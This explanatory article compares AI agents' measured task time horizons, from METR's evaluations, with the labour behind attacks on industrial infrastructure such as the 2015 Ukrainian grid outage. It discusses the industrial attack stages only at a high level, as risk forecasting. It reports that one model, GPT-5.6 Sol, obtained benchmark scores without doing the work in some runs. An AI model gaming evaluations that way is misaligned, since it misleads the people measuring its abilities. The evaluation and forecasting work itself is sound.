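# AI agent task horizons and the duration of attacks on industrial infrastructure

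## The two durations and the terms they need

The time horizon of an AI agent is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need for the same work. In May 2026, METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. Serious attacks on power grids, plants and other industrial systems have run on a different timescale. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), which reconstructs the attack from public accounts, says a utility in western Ukraine was sent a deceptive email at the end of March, almost nine months earlier, and treats such emails as a likely way in.

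Agents' horizons have been doubling every few months, but the number of doublings needed to get from 16 hours to nine months is unknown because the two durations use different units. METR counts hours of human work, while the nine months are calendar time, and nobody can work out from the dates alone how many hours the attackers worked.

### Agents and industrial control systems

A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps without a human directing each one. The model writes an action, such as a computer command. Surrounding software, which METR calls a scaffold, carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next action. The loop continues until the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text. Before each evaluation, METR's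 staff try out scaffolds on a small set of tasks and fix failures caused by the setup, so a published horizon describes a model with a particular scaffold. The horizon does not measure how long the agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

An industrial control system consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, places these systems in a wider class called operational technology, which also includes building automation and transport systems. The basic unit of an industrial control system is the control loop, in which a sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set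 point, the value the operators want, and sends a command to an actuator, which may be a valve, a switch or a motor. The actuator changes the process, and the cycle repeats at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes. Operators watch the process and adjust the set points from a screen. Some systems are confined to a single plant, while others cover a whole grid or pipeline, with one control centre collecting readings from distant sites and sending commands back.

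Control systems act directly on the physical world. A fault in one can open a breaker or overfill a tank, while a fault in an office computer usually means lost data, money or time. NIST traces many of the differences between the two kinds of computing to this direct physical effect. In a plant, safety comes first, then the integrity and availability of the system, then the confidentiality of its data. NIST advises owners to test even security patches under field conditions before installing them. The equipment also stays in service for a long time.

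Early industrial control systems were isolated and used specialised hardware and proprietary protocols. Owners have since connected them to business networks, added remote access and bought standard computers and operating systems, which has removed much of that isolation.

### The two stages of an industrial attack

A connection between the office and the plant gives an attacker a route in, but the attacker must still work out what to do there. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, is mainly about this gap. It adds a second stage to a model that Lockheed Martin analysts made in 2011 for intrusions into office networks. Its unit is the campaign, meaning all the connected work of one attacker against one target or set of targets, from first preparation to effect or discovery.

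Stage 1 is the intrusion, which resembles ordinary espionage. The attacker studies the target, chooses a way in, gains access (usually to the business network), sets up communication with the machines inside, and then explores the network and copies information. The business network holds much of what an attacker needs to know about a plant's engineering and operations. The intrusion is complete once the attacker has breached the control system's security and can move on to attacking the industrial process. Some campaigns can skip most of this work because an owner has connected control equipment directly to the internet or a supplier has already lost the relevant information.

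Stage 2 is the attack on the physical process. The attacker develops a capability for one specific installation, tests it on similar or identical equipment, then delivers and executes it. Assante and Lee expect most development to happen away from the target, using data copied during the intrusion, since only a brazen attacker would experiment on a live plant. They therefore allow for a significant lag between the intrusion and the attack, when defenders can see little. To have a serious physical effect, the attacker may have to buy the same equipment the plant uses.

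The extra stage exists because engineers build each control system around its own process. An attacker who wants a predictable result has to learn the process, the design decisions behind it and its safety systems. How much the attacker must learn, and so how much work the attack requires, depends on the aim. According to Assante and Lee, interrupting a control system is far easier than manipulating the process in a planned way or keeping the ability to strike again.

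The evidence behind the model is thin, as Assante and Lee more or less concede when they describe the forensic record in this field as sparse. They applied the model to two campaigns, Havex and Stuxnet. Havex involved at least three years of espionage with no documented second stage. Stuxnet reportedly destroyed centrifuges in Iran and may have begun as early as 2006. The Ukrainian outage came two months after their paper. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC, 2016), a joint study by SANS and the information-sharing centre of the North American electricity industry, concludes that the attackers completed both stages. Assante and Lee were two of the study's three analysts, so it is not an independent test of their model. The study rates the capacity for long reconnaissance as the attackers' strongest asset, above their tools. However, the analysts had no reports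 of reconnaissance being observed before the intrusion, and inferred it from how well the attackers had coordinated the final operation.

### Calendar duration, dwell time and active labour

Work that happens out of the victim's sight is one reason why "how long did the attack take?" has several answers.

Calendar duration is the time between the first and last known events of a campaign, whether or not anyone was working. It depends on which event is counted as the first, and a different choice can double the figure even though the attackers' work was the same. Counting from the email of March 2015, the Ukrainian campaign lasted almost nine months up to the outage. Idaho National Laboratory also lists an earlier wave of emails, in May 2014, as a likely source of access, so it counts 575 days, or about 19 months.

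Dwell time is the time between when an intruder first gains access and when it is detected. It leaves out everything the attacker did before getting in, and its end depends on the defenders as much as on the attacker. E-ISAC writes that weaknesses in the utilities' networks gave the attackers the opportunity to remain for "six months or more". This figure concerns dwell time because it describes how long they could have been present. The operators noticed the attack on the afternoon of the outage, when they saw their breakers opening. A quieter intruder could have stayed much longer while doing very little.

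Active labour is the total number of hours that everyone involved worked on a campaign. It includes development and testing on the attacker's own premises, which leave no trace in the victim's records, and excludes nights, holidays and weeks of waiting. Outside investigators can rarely observe it. Of these quantities, only active labour is measured in the same unit as the time horizon.

Nine months contain about 6,570 hours, but one person working 40 hours a week for those 39 weeks works 1,560 hours. The other staffing levels below are illustrations, not estimates of any real attack.

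| Nine months, counted as | Hours | Multiple of a 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one eight-hour day a week | 312 | about 20 |
| One person, 40 hours a week | 1,560 | about 98 |
| Clock hours | 6,570 | about 411 |
| Five people, 40 hours a week each | 7,800 | about 488 |

Labour adds up across people, so a team of five can work more hours in nine months than the nine months contain. The team puts in 25 times as much labour as the part-time attacker over the same period. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would have to double a little over four times to match the part-time attacker's labour and almost nine times to match the team's.

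### The argument in four steps

The reasoning that leads from agents' horizons to industrial attacks has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents have a time horizon, H.
2. A campaign against an industrial system needs work of length L.
3. H keeps doubling, once every d months.
4. Therefore H reaches L at a date that anyone can calculate, d × log₂(L/H) months from now.

If H is 16 hours and L is the 1,560 hours of one full-time attacker, the ratio of L to H is 97.5. Its base-2 logarithm is about 6.6, so the wait is 6.6 doubling times. Because of the logarithm, errors in H and L have a fairly small effect, and doubling L adds only one doubling time. An error in d changes the whole wait in proportion. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, gives some idea of how large these errors are likely to be.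 METR treats the time that people need for each task as exactly known. When the reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in those times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the formula, a factor of 2.3 in H moves the date by 1.2 doubling times, and a 10% error in d moves it by about two thirds of a doubling time.

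Errors of that size would blur the date without overturning the argument. The objections to the premises go deeper.

The horizon H is measured on self-contained software tasks with clear success criteria, and agents do worse on messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 35% of its own research tasks of four to eight hours.

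It is doubtful whether a campaign has a length L. Under METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a campaign may be largely a collection of short tasks.

The research group Epoch AI finds in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It warns that work with harder-to-verify results may not have sped up in the same way.

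The conclusion rests on wrongly equating a crossing on a chart with a real-world ability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from company data that extrapolations of METR's measurements already overstate the length of the real research tasks that agents can accomplish.

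## What a task time horizon measures

In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. METR estimated this figure from a curve rather than from the model's success rate on a batch of twelve-hour tasks. It ran the model on about 230 tasks, most of them much shorter, fitted the curve to the successes and failures, and found the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

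### Timing people and running agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the method, takes its tasks from three collections. The first holds single decisions that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. The second, HCAST, covers programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with tasks that take from about a minute to about 30 hours. Examples include looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia (one minute), repairing the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes). The third and smallest, RE-Bench, consists of open-ended machine-learning research problems that METR counts as eight hours each. Every task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

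METR measures how long most of these tasks take by paying skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt them. They work in the same computing environment as the agents while METR records their screens, and they earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours of work.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it. For two times, this is the square root of their product, so two and eight hours give a length of four hours, whereas an ordinary average would give five. METR says in a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations that ordinary averages would raise its figures by about 25%. Leaving out failed attempts also makes the lengths shorter, because someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than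 that, and METR does not use that information. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, as with most of the longer tasks, a researcher estimates its length.

The agent then attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs, and METR now reports six. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. On the research problems, the pass mark is the average score people reached in about eight hours, so an agent that reaches most of that score still fails. Staff also look for runs where the agent got the score without doing the work, and rescore them.

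### The curve

METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls with the length of the task along an S-shaped curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes people, p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h the two logarithms cancel and p is one half. The slope b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two costs the agent as much as going from eight to 16. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which changes only the scale of b.)

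METR fits h and b separately for each agent, choosing the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts an 80% chance of success.

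For Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours. The March post gives an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes after a correction that raised it by 9%, so the uncorrected value is about 70 minutes. These two points determine b. Setting p to 0.8 in the formula gives b × log₂(h/t) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Twelve hours is about 10.3 times 70 minutes, or 3.36 doublings, so b is about 1.39 / 3.36, or 0.41.

The formula predicts a success rate for any task length. A 160-hour task, or four weeks of full-time work, is 3.74 doublings above the 50% horizon. Multiplying that by 0.41 gives about 1.5, and 1/(1 + e^1.5) is about 18%. Taken at face value, the formula implies that a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete nearly one in five tasks that take a skilled person a month.

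### A different curve for the same model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler rule in 2025, in which an agent has the same risk of failing in every hour of a task, counted in human hours. A long task is then like a long chain of steps, any of which can ruin the whole. Success decays as a radioactive substance does, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

p(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Under Ord's rule, a model with a 12-hour horizon has its chance of success halved by every extra 12 hours of task length. A 160-hour task is 13.3 of these half-lives long, so the predicted success rate is about 0.01%. METR's curve, on which each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third, gives a success rate about 1,800 times higher.

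Weibull curves, which statisticians use for survival times, lie in between. They allow the risk of failure to fall or rise as the work goes on, and Ord's rule is the special case in which the risk stays constant. METR fitted a Weibull curve to its data, and on task families left out of the fit, it predicted about as well as METR's own curve. The table gives results for all three curves at a 12-hour horizon, with the first two drawn through the same 80% point at 70 minutes.

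| Length of task | METR's curve | Weibull curve | Ord's constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 minutes | 80% | 80% | 93% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 67% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 29% | 10% |
| 160 hours | 18% | 9% | 0.01% |

The data behind these figures cannot settle the bottom row, because none of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. The evidence from shorter tasks counts somewhat against a constant risk. With a half-life of 12 hours, Ord's rule puts the 80% horizon at almost four hours, whereas the alternatives that METR tried put it between roughly 70 and 140 minutes. However, a rule that is wrong about one-hour tasks can still be more accurate than the alternatives for month-long ones.

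METR's own curve has a weakness here too. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and because the formula treats such failures as almost impossible, fitting it to them flattens the whole curve. METR tested the effect by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one, and the 80% horizon rose to more than two hours. With those values, the predicted success rate on a 160-hour task falls from 18% to 7% or less. I would not rely on the 18% figure, because a forecast about a month of work should not depend on occasional failures in ten-minute tasks.

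METR's November 2026 update added tasks estimated to take far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

### How firm the 12 hours are

The 50% horizon is more reliable than estimates from the tail of the curve, but it is still imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6, METR reported 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. When METR dropped the tasks it had made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed the handful of RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR suspects that the model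 is simply good at problems of that type.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The largest values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. One correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, although METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

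The tasks are also not a sample from any defined population. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January without rigid selection criteria, and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

### What 50% and 80% mean

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can differ widely from one task to another. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again helps with the mixed third but not with the tasks it always fails. Reading the 18% above as "try six times and expect one success" assumes that the attempts are independent, and these results suggest that many are not.

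Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success threshold doesn't measure reliability, which he regards as the main problem with these models. The 80% horizons partly support his objection, since they were about five times shorter than the 50% horizons in the original paper and are ten times shorter for Opus 4.6. But both horizons come from the same curve, which has only two parameters, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

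The method cannot measure time horizons at higher reliability levels such as 99%. For Opus 4.6, METR's formula would put the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, and Ord's rule would put it at about ten minutes. METR publishes no 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them, because if 2% of the tasks were broken, no model would score 99% at any length.

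*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the opposite complaint, that a fixed success threshold is unfair because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. On the two collections of longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of the 558 attempts that Kwa and colleagues counted. METR gives those failures little weight because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Comparing agents with fallible people makes sense for judging whether agents have reached human level, but an agent's absolute success rate matters more for an attack in which one failed stage ends the campaign.

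### Why hours of human work

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the paper, explains why tasks are measured by the time they take people. Agents seemed to fail more from being unable to string many steps together than from lacking the skill for a single step, and human time roughly reflects the number of steps. The data supported this, with the logarithm of human time accounting for about 83% of the variation in average success rates across all the models. Its correlation with success was 0.91, stronger than the average correlation of 0.73 between different models' results.

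Those figures cover tasks from one second to 30 hours, a range so wide that almost any sensible measure of difficulty would predict results well. Human time is a much weaker predictor among tasks of similar length, as the three-way split in GPT-5's results shows.

Some work, such as searching an enormous text for one item, takes people a long time but is easy for a machine, and METR does not count it as one long task. Other work is quick for people but hard for a machine. When METR applied its method to tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software, partly because models process images poorly. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Some mismatches are unexplained. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, a job's price had no correlation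 with a model's success, although price ought to track the hours an engineer would need.

### Whose hours, and on what kind of work

The hours in a time horizon are the time a person would take to do the task. Agents usually finish sooner because they take fewer actions and need to look up less. For example, an agent often writes in one go a program that a person would build up in stages.

The human times also come from people who are skilled but new to the job. METR compares its timed professionals to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who knows the field but has never seen this code before. When METR had outside contractors fix problems in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio held at 12 hours, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would cover work that takes an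 insider between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. An intruder in an unfamiliar plant also starts out as a newcomer but may not be one after six months inside, so an hour of the intruder's work late in a campaign may correspond to several of METR's hours.

The tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, and he bases much of his case on the benchmark paper's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgement. The agent neither cooperates nor competes with anyone, and few tasks limit its resources or punish mistakes. Most of these conditions are reversed for attackers in a defended network, where defenders react and a single error can expose the intrusion.

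Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including novelty, scarce resources and the need to coordinate in real time. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, after accounting for the task's length. Success rose about as fast over time on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, which is some evidence that progress will extend beyond the benchmark. But the average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above eight, while writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15 by the paper's estimate. The result is therefore weak evidence about much messier work. The judgement tasks in the November update suggest that a gap remains. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

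METR is wary of horizons measured in months or years. Its tasks are self-contained and involve no interaction with people, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. In its January note, METR asks whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's regular feedback or entirely on its own, and says there is no right answer. Similarly, a horizon of 1,560 hours, the labour of one full-time attacker over nine months, could describe an agent that runs a campaign alone or one that still needs a human operator to decide what to do next.

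## How long software task horizons are and how fast they grow

AI agents can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week, and the length of those tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports both figures and credits them to the news site The Information. They refer to an update that METR published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal names GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, as one of the models that can do a week's work. He gives no confidence intervals or success rate, though the rate is presumably METR's usual 50%. If so, the best published horizon has risen from 12 hours, for a model released in February, to about 40 hours.

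### The November update

METR needed longer tasks because its old ones had become too easy for the best models, but it has weaker evidence about how long the new tasks take people. According to Faisal, most of the human times are now estimates rather than timings. If the researchers estimated every task at twice its real length, the 40 hours would really be 20. The doubling time would also be wrong if they overestimated long tasks more than short ones.

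The update also includes tests of judgement on work that a program cannot score. In one task, models designed evaluations and METR's staff graded them. The staff found none of the evaluations useful, but the grades have risen. A year ago every model was "clearly below the bar", while Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, reached "borderline above the bar". In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

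Newsroom America attributes the gap to how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Code and mathematics can be scored automatically, but the choice of a research direction can't, because its success is hard to define and slow to show. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of benchmark results, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

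The 3.6-month figure applies to checkable work. How fast judgement is improving remains unclear, because METR has only a few tasks that test it, and two grades a year apart are too few to show a trend. The difference matters for an attack on a plant because an intruder learns at once whether a login worked, but may not learn whether a plan to disturb the physical process was sound until the day of the attack.

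### The series from GPT-4 onwards

The table shows METR's earlier measurements. Confidence intervals matter most for the recent models, so it gives them from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | | Not applied |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | | Not applied |
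| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | | Not applied |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min (original task suite) | Not applied |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 hours | Applied |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Added to METR's chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | Applied |

The first four horizons come from the table METR published in January 2026, when it introduced a larger task suite called Time Horizon 1.1. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would lower GPT-5's horizon to about 2 hours 50 minutes and Opus 4.5's to about 4 hours 15 minutes. A cut of that size is a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress at the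 November rate.

The change of suite in January had a larger effect on some models. METR added tasks that take people longer and removed flawed ones, as the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* describes. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 56%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while Opus 4.5's rose by only 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes. The two models came out three and a half months apart, so their horizons imply a doubling time of 3.3 months on the original suite and 6.2 months on the newer one. Since the models themselves had not changed, a doubling time calculated from two neighbouring points depends as much on the tasks as on progress.

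The series also has gaps because METR evaluates only the models it has time for, prioritizes those whose results inform a risk assessment, and publishes a horizon only when it is confident in the estimate. As of August 2026, it had not published one for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The highest horizon on the chart at any date may therefore be lower than that of the best model available.

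### Four doubling times

METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against the models' release dates, and calculates the doubling time from the slope. The doubling time depends heavily on the earliest release date included in the fit.

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original suite | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Models since 2023, January 2026 table | 131 days (4.3 months) | 7 times |
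| Models since 2024, January 2026 table | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The estimates from these windows differ by more than noise would explain, so horizons have not grown at one steady rate since 2019. The expected wait for any given task length is 2.4 times as long with a seven-month doubling time as with an 89-day one.

A long window averages over more models, which makes it less sensitive to one unusual result, but it mixes the present with years in which companies built and trained models differently. A short window describes the current pace better and has less data behind it. Three models from the first table show both effects. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled every 5.7 months, and from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 it doubled every 3.2 months. That looks like a clear acceleration. However, the second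 figure depends on the value for Opus 4.6, whose interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that interval the doubling time would be 4.9 months, and at the top it would be 1.9 months. (The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since METR tested both models on largely the same tasks and an unrepresentative task would tend to shift both results in the same direction.)

Reinforcement learning is a plausible reason for a real change of pace around 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before then and tenfold a year since, and links the faster rate to this kind of training. A company could multiply the computing power it used for reinforcement learning without spending much more overall, as long as that was a small share of its computing budget. Once the share is sizeable, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The post therefore predicted a return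 to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, so the November update shows no slowdown yet, although the prediction covers another year.

Growth could instead be speeding up, with each doubling arriving sooner than the last. Doubling times of 7 months, then 131 days, then 89 days would fit that pattern. METR tested a version of this idea on models released up to March 2025 by fitting a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but a plain exponential fitted much better. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, because the data show no sign of levelling off and tiny changes in them would move the predicted ceiling enormously. The November doubling time of about 110 days is longer than the 89 days measured in January, which is weak evidence against continuing acceleration. The March correction explains little of the difference,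 since reducing the newest models' time horizons by 20% would lengthen the 89 days only to about 93.

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, suggests instead that progress has sped up. The study found that the company's own index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But the index does not measure time horizons, and it covers only one company, which may partly have been catching up with its rivals. METR also cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast by comparison.

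### Growth at 80% success

How fast horizons grow also depends on the success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collects METR's original figures for the leading models of mid-2025. OpenAI's o3, released in April, had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. GPT-5 raised these to 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. Opus 4.5, released in November, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Over those seven months, the 50% horizon tripled, doubling about every 4.4 months, while the 80% horizon grew by a third, which would mean a doubling time of about 17 months.

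*AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, projected an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. One reader of tdo's post took GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating path. The reader was right about 2025, since Opus 4.5, the last model METR added that year, reached only a ninth of the projected horizon. But the stall ended less than three months later, when Opus 4.6 reached 1 hour 16 minutes on the newer suite.

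METR says that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar over the whole series, and expects the same for higher success rates that it cannot measure. The 2025 episode is consistent with this, but shows that the two trends can diverge for most of a year. For an attacker who needs a reliable agent, the 50% doubling time may therefore not hold from one model to the next.

### The ceiling of the old task suite

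When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. The suite had few tasks longer than eight hours and even fewer longer than 16, so the fitted curves for the best models were poorly constrained at long task lengths.

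Under the formula for METR's curve, a single result on a long task can change an agent's horizon considerably. Suppose an agent passes five of ten tasks that each take 16 hours. Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then 16 hours. If it passes one more, its success rate at that length is 60%, and with the slope that fits Opus 4.6, its horizon rises to about 32 hours. With seven passes the horizon is 67 hours, and with eight it is almost 170. In practice, results on shorter tasks limit these increases somewhat, but a couple more passes can still move the horizon from two working days to more than a working week.

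This is why the upper ends of the intervals are so high. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and suggested that the chart might soon be obsolete. The interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, fits entirely inside it. But Mythos Preview did better on the same tasks, so the suite could rank the two models more reliably than it could measure how long a task either of them could do.

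Cheating makes these measurements more uncertain. In June 2026 METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that in some runs obtained the score without doing the work. Its horizon was 11.3 hours when METR scored those runs most strictly, 71 hours under a more lenient treatment, and more than 270 hours under the most lenient. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a far wider range than for any earlier measurement in the series. The gap is more than four and a half doublings, or almost a year and a half of progress at the November rate.

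Scoring a run as a failure when the agent cheats seems fair, because the agent has not shown that it can do the task. But it may have been able to do the task honestly and taken the shortcut because it was quicker, in which case a failure understates its ability. Dropping the run avoids assuming either that the agent could have done the task or that it couldn't, but it leaves fewer long tasks to fit the curve to, and perhaps an unrepresentative selection of them if agents cheat more on work they find hard. Scoring is especially awkward for attacks, because an attacker who reaches the goal in an unintended way has still succeeded.

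Longer tasks, like those in the November set, raise the ceiling but don't address cheating. METR's title for the update ends with the statement that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### The objection from small samples

Critics had raised the shortage of data before the ceiling became a problem. The Decoder, citing an analysis by the researcher Shashwat Goel, objects that METR's test "only covers 14 samples". The full suite has well over a hundred tasks, so the number makes sense only as a count of tasks near the length at which the leading models were being compared. On that reading, the objection is serious. If 14 tasks alone determined the estimate and a model passed half of them, the 95% margin on its success rate would be about 26 percentage points either way. With the slope used above, that margin corresponds to a factor of seven in the horizon in either direction.

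Witkin also argues that METR's human times come from a very small and biased sample drawn from the researchers' own peers, and that METR has been less open about this than about how artificial its tasks are. He is partly right, since most of the professionals METR timed attended one of the world's top 100 universities and are not typical programmers. Timing slower people would raise every horizon but would not necessarily change the doubling time.

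METR concedes much of the criticism about individual models but defends the trend. It said the upper limit of more than 20 hours for Opus 4.5 was probably noise from limited data, and its wide published intervals also reflect this uncertainty. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that a co-author of the original paper has explained why he thinks its central findings survive the criticism. METR's explanatory notes give some support for that view. The exponential pattern appears at both success rates, and METR found similar growth in other fields of work, though at very different task lengths.

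The defence is strong for the claim that horizons have grown exponentially. The horizons of GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of about 200, and sampling error could plausibly explain only a small part of that. The defence is weaker for the exact growth rate in any one year, which depends mostly on a few dozen long tasks and a handful of models. Estimates of the doubling time since 2023 range from about three months to a little over four, and the data do not justify choosing a value within that range.

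## Horizons measured on cyber tasks and on everyday research work

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, but only about 3.2 hours on offensive cybersecurity tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. In everyday work at AI companies, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person minutes. A horizon therefore depends on the kind of work as well as the model. There is much less data on the work closest to an attack on an industrial plant than on software.

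### Horizons on cyber tasks

Peters (2025), working alone, made an early estimate of horizons on cyber tasks in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applying METR's method to five benchmarks with tasks that take experts between half a second and 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts six minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every five months.

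Peters later listed the weaknesses of this work. Each model attempted each task only once, and the human times were largely AI-assisted estimates. All the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into purpose-built systems to find a hidden piece of text. Times from such competitions can also understate a task's length if they record the first team to finish, because that team is faster than a typical expert.

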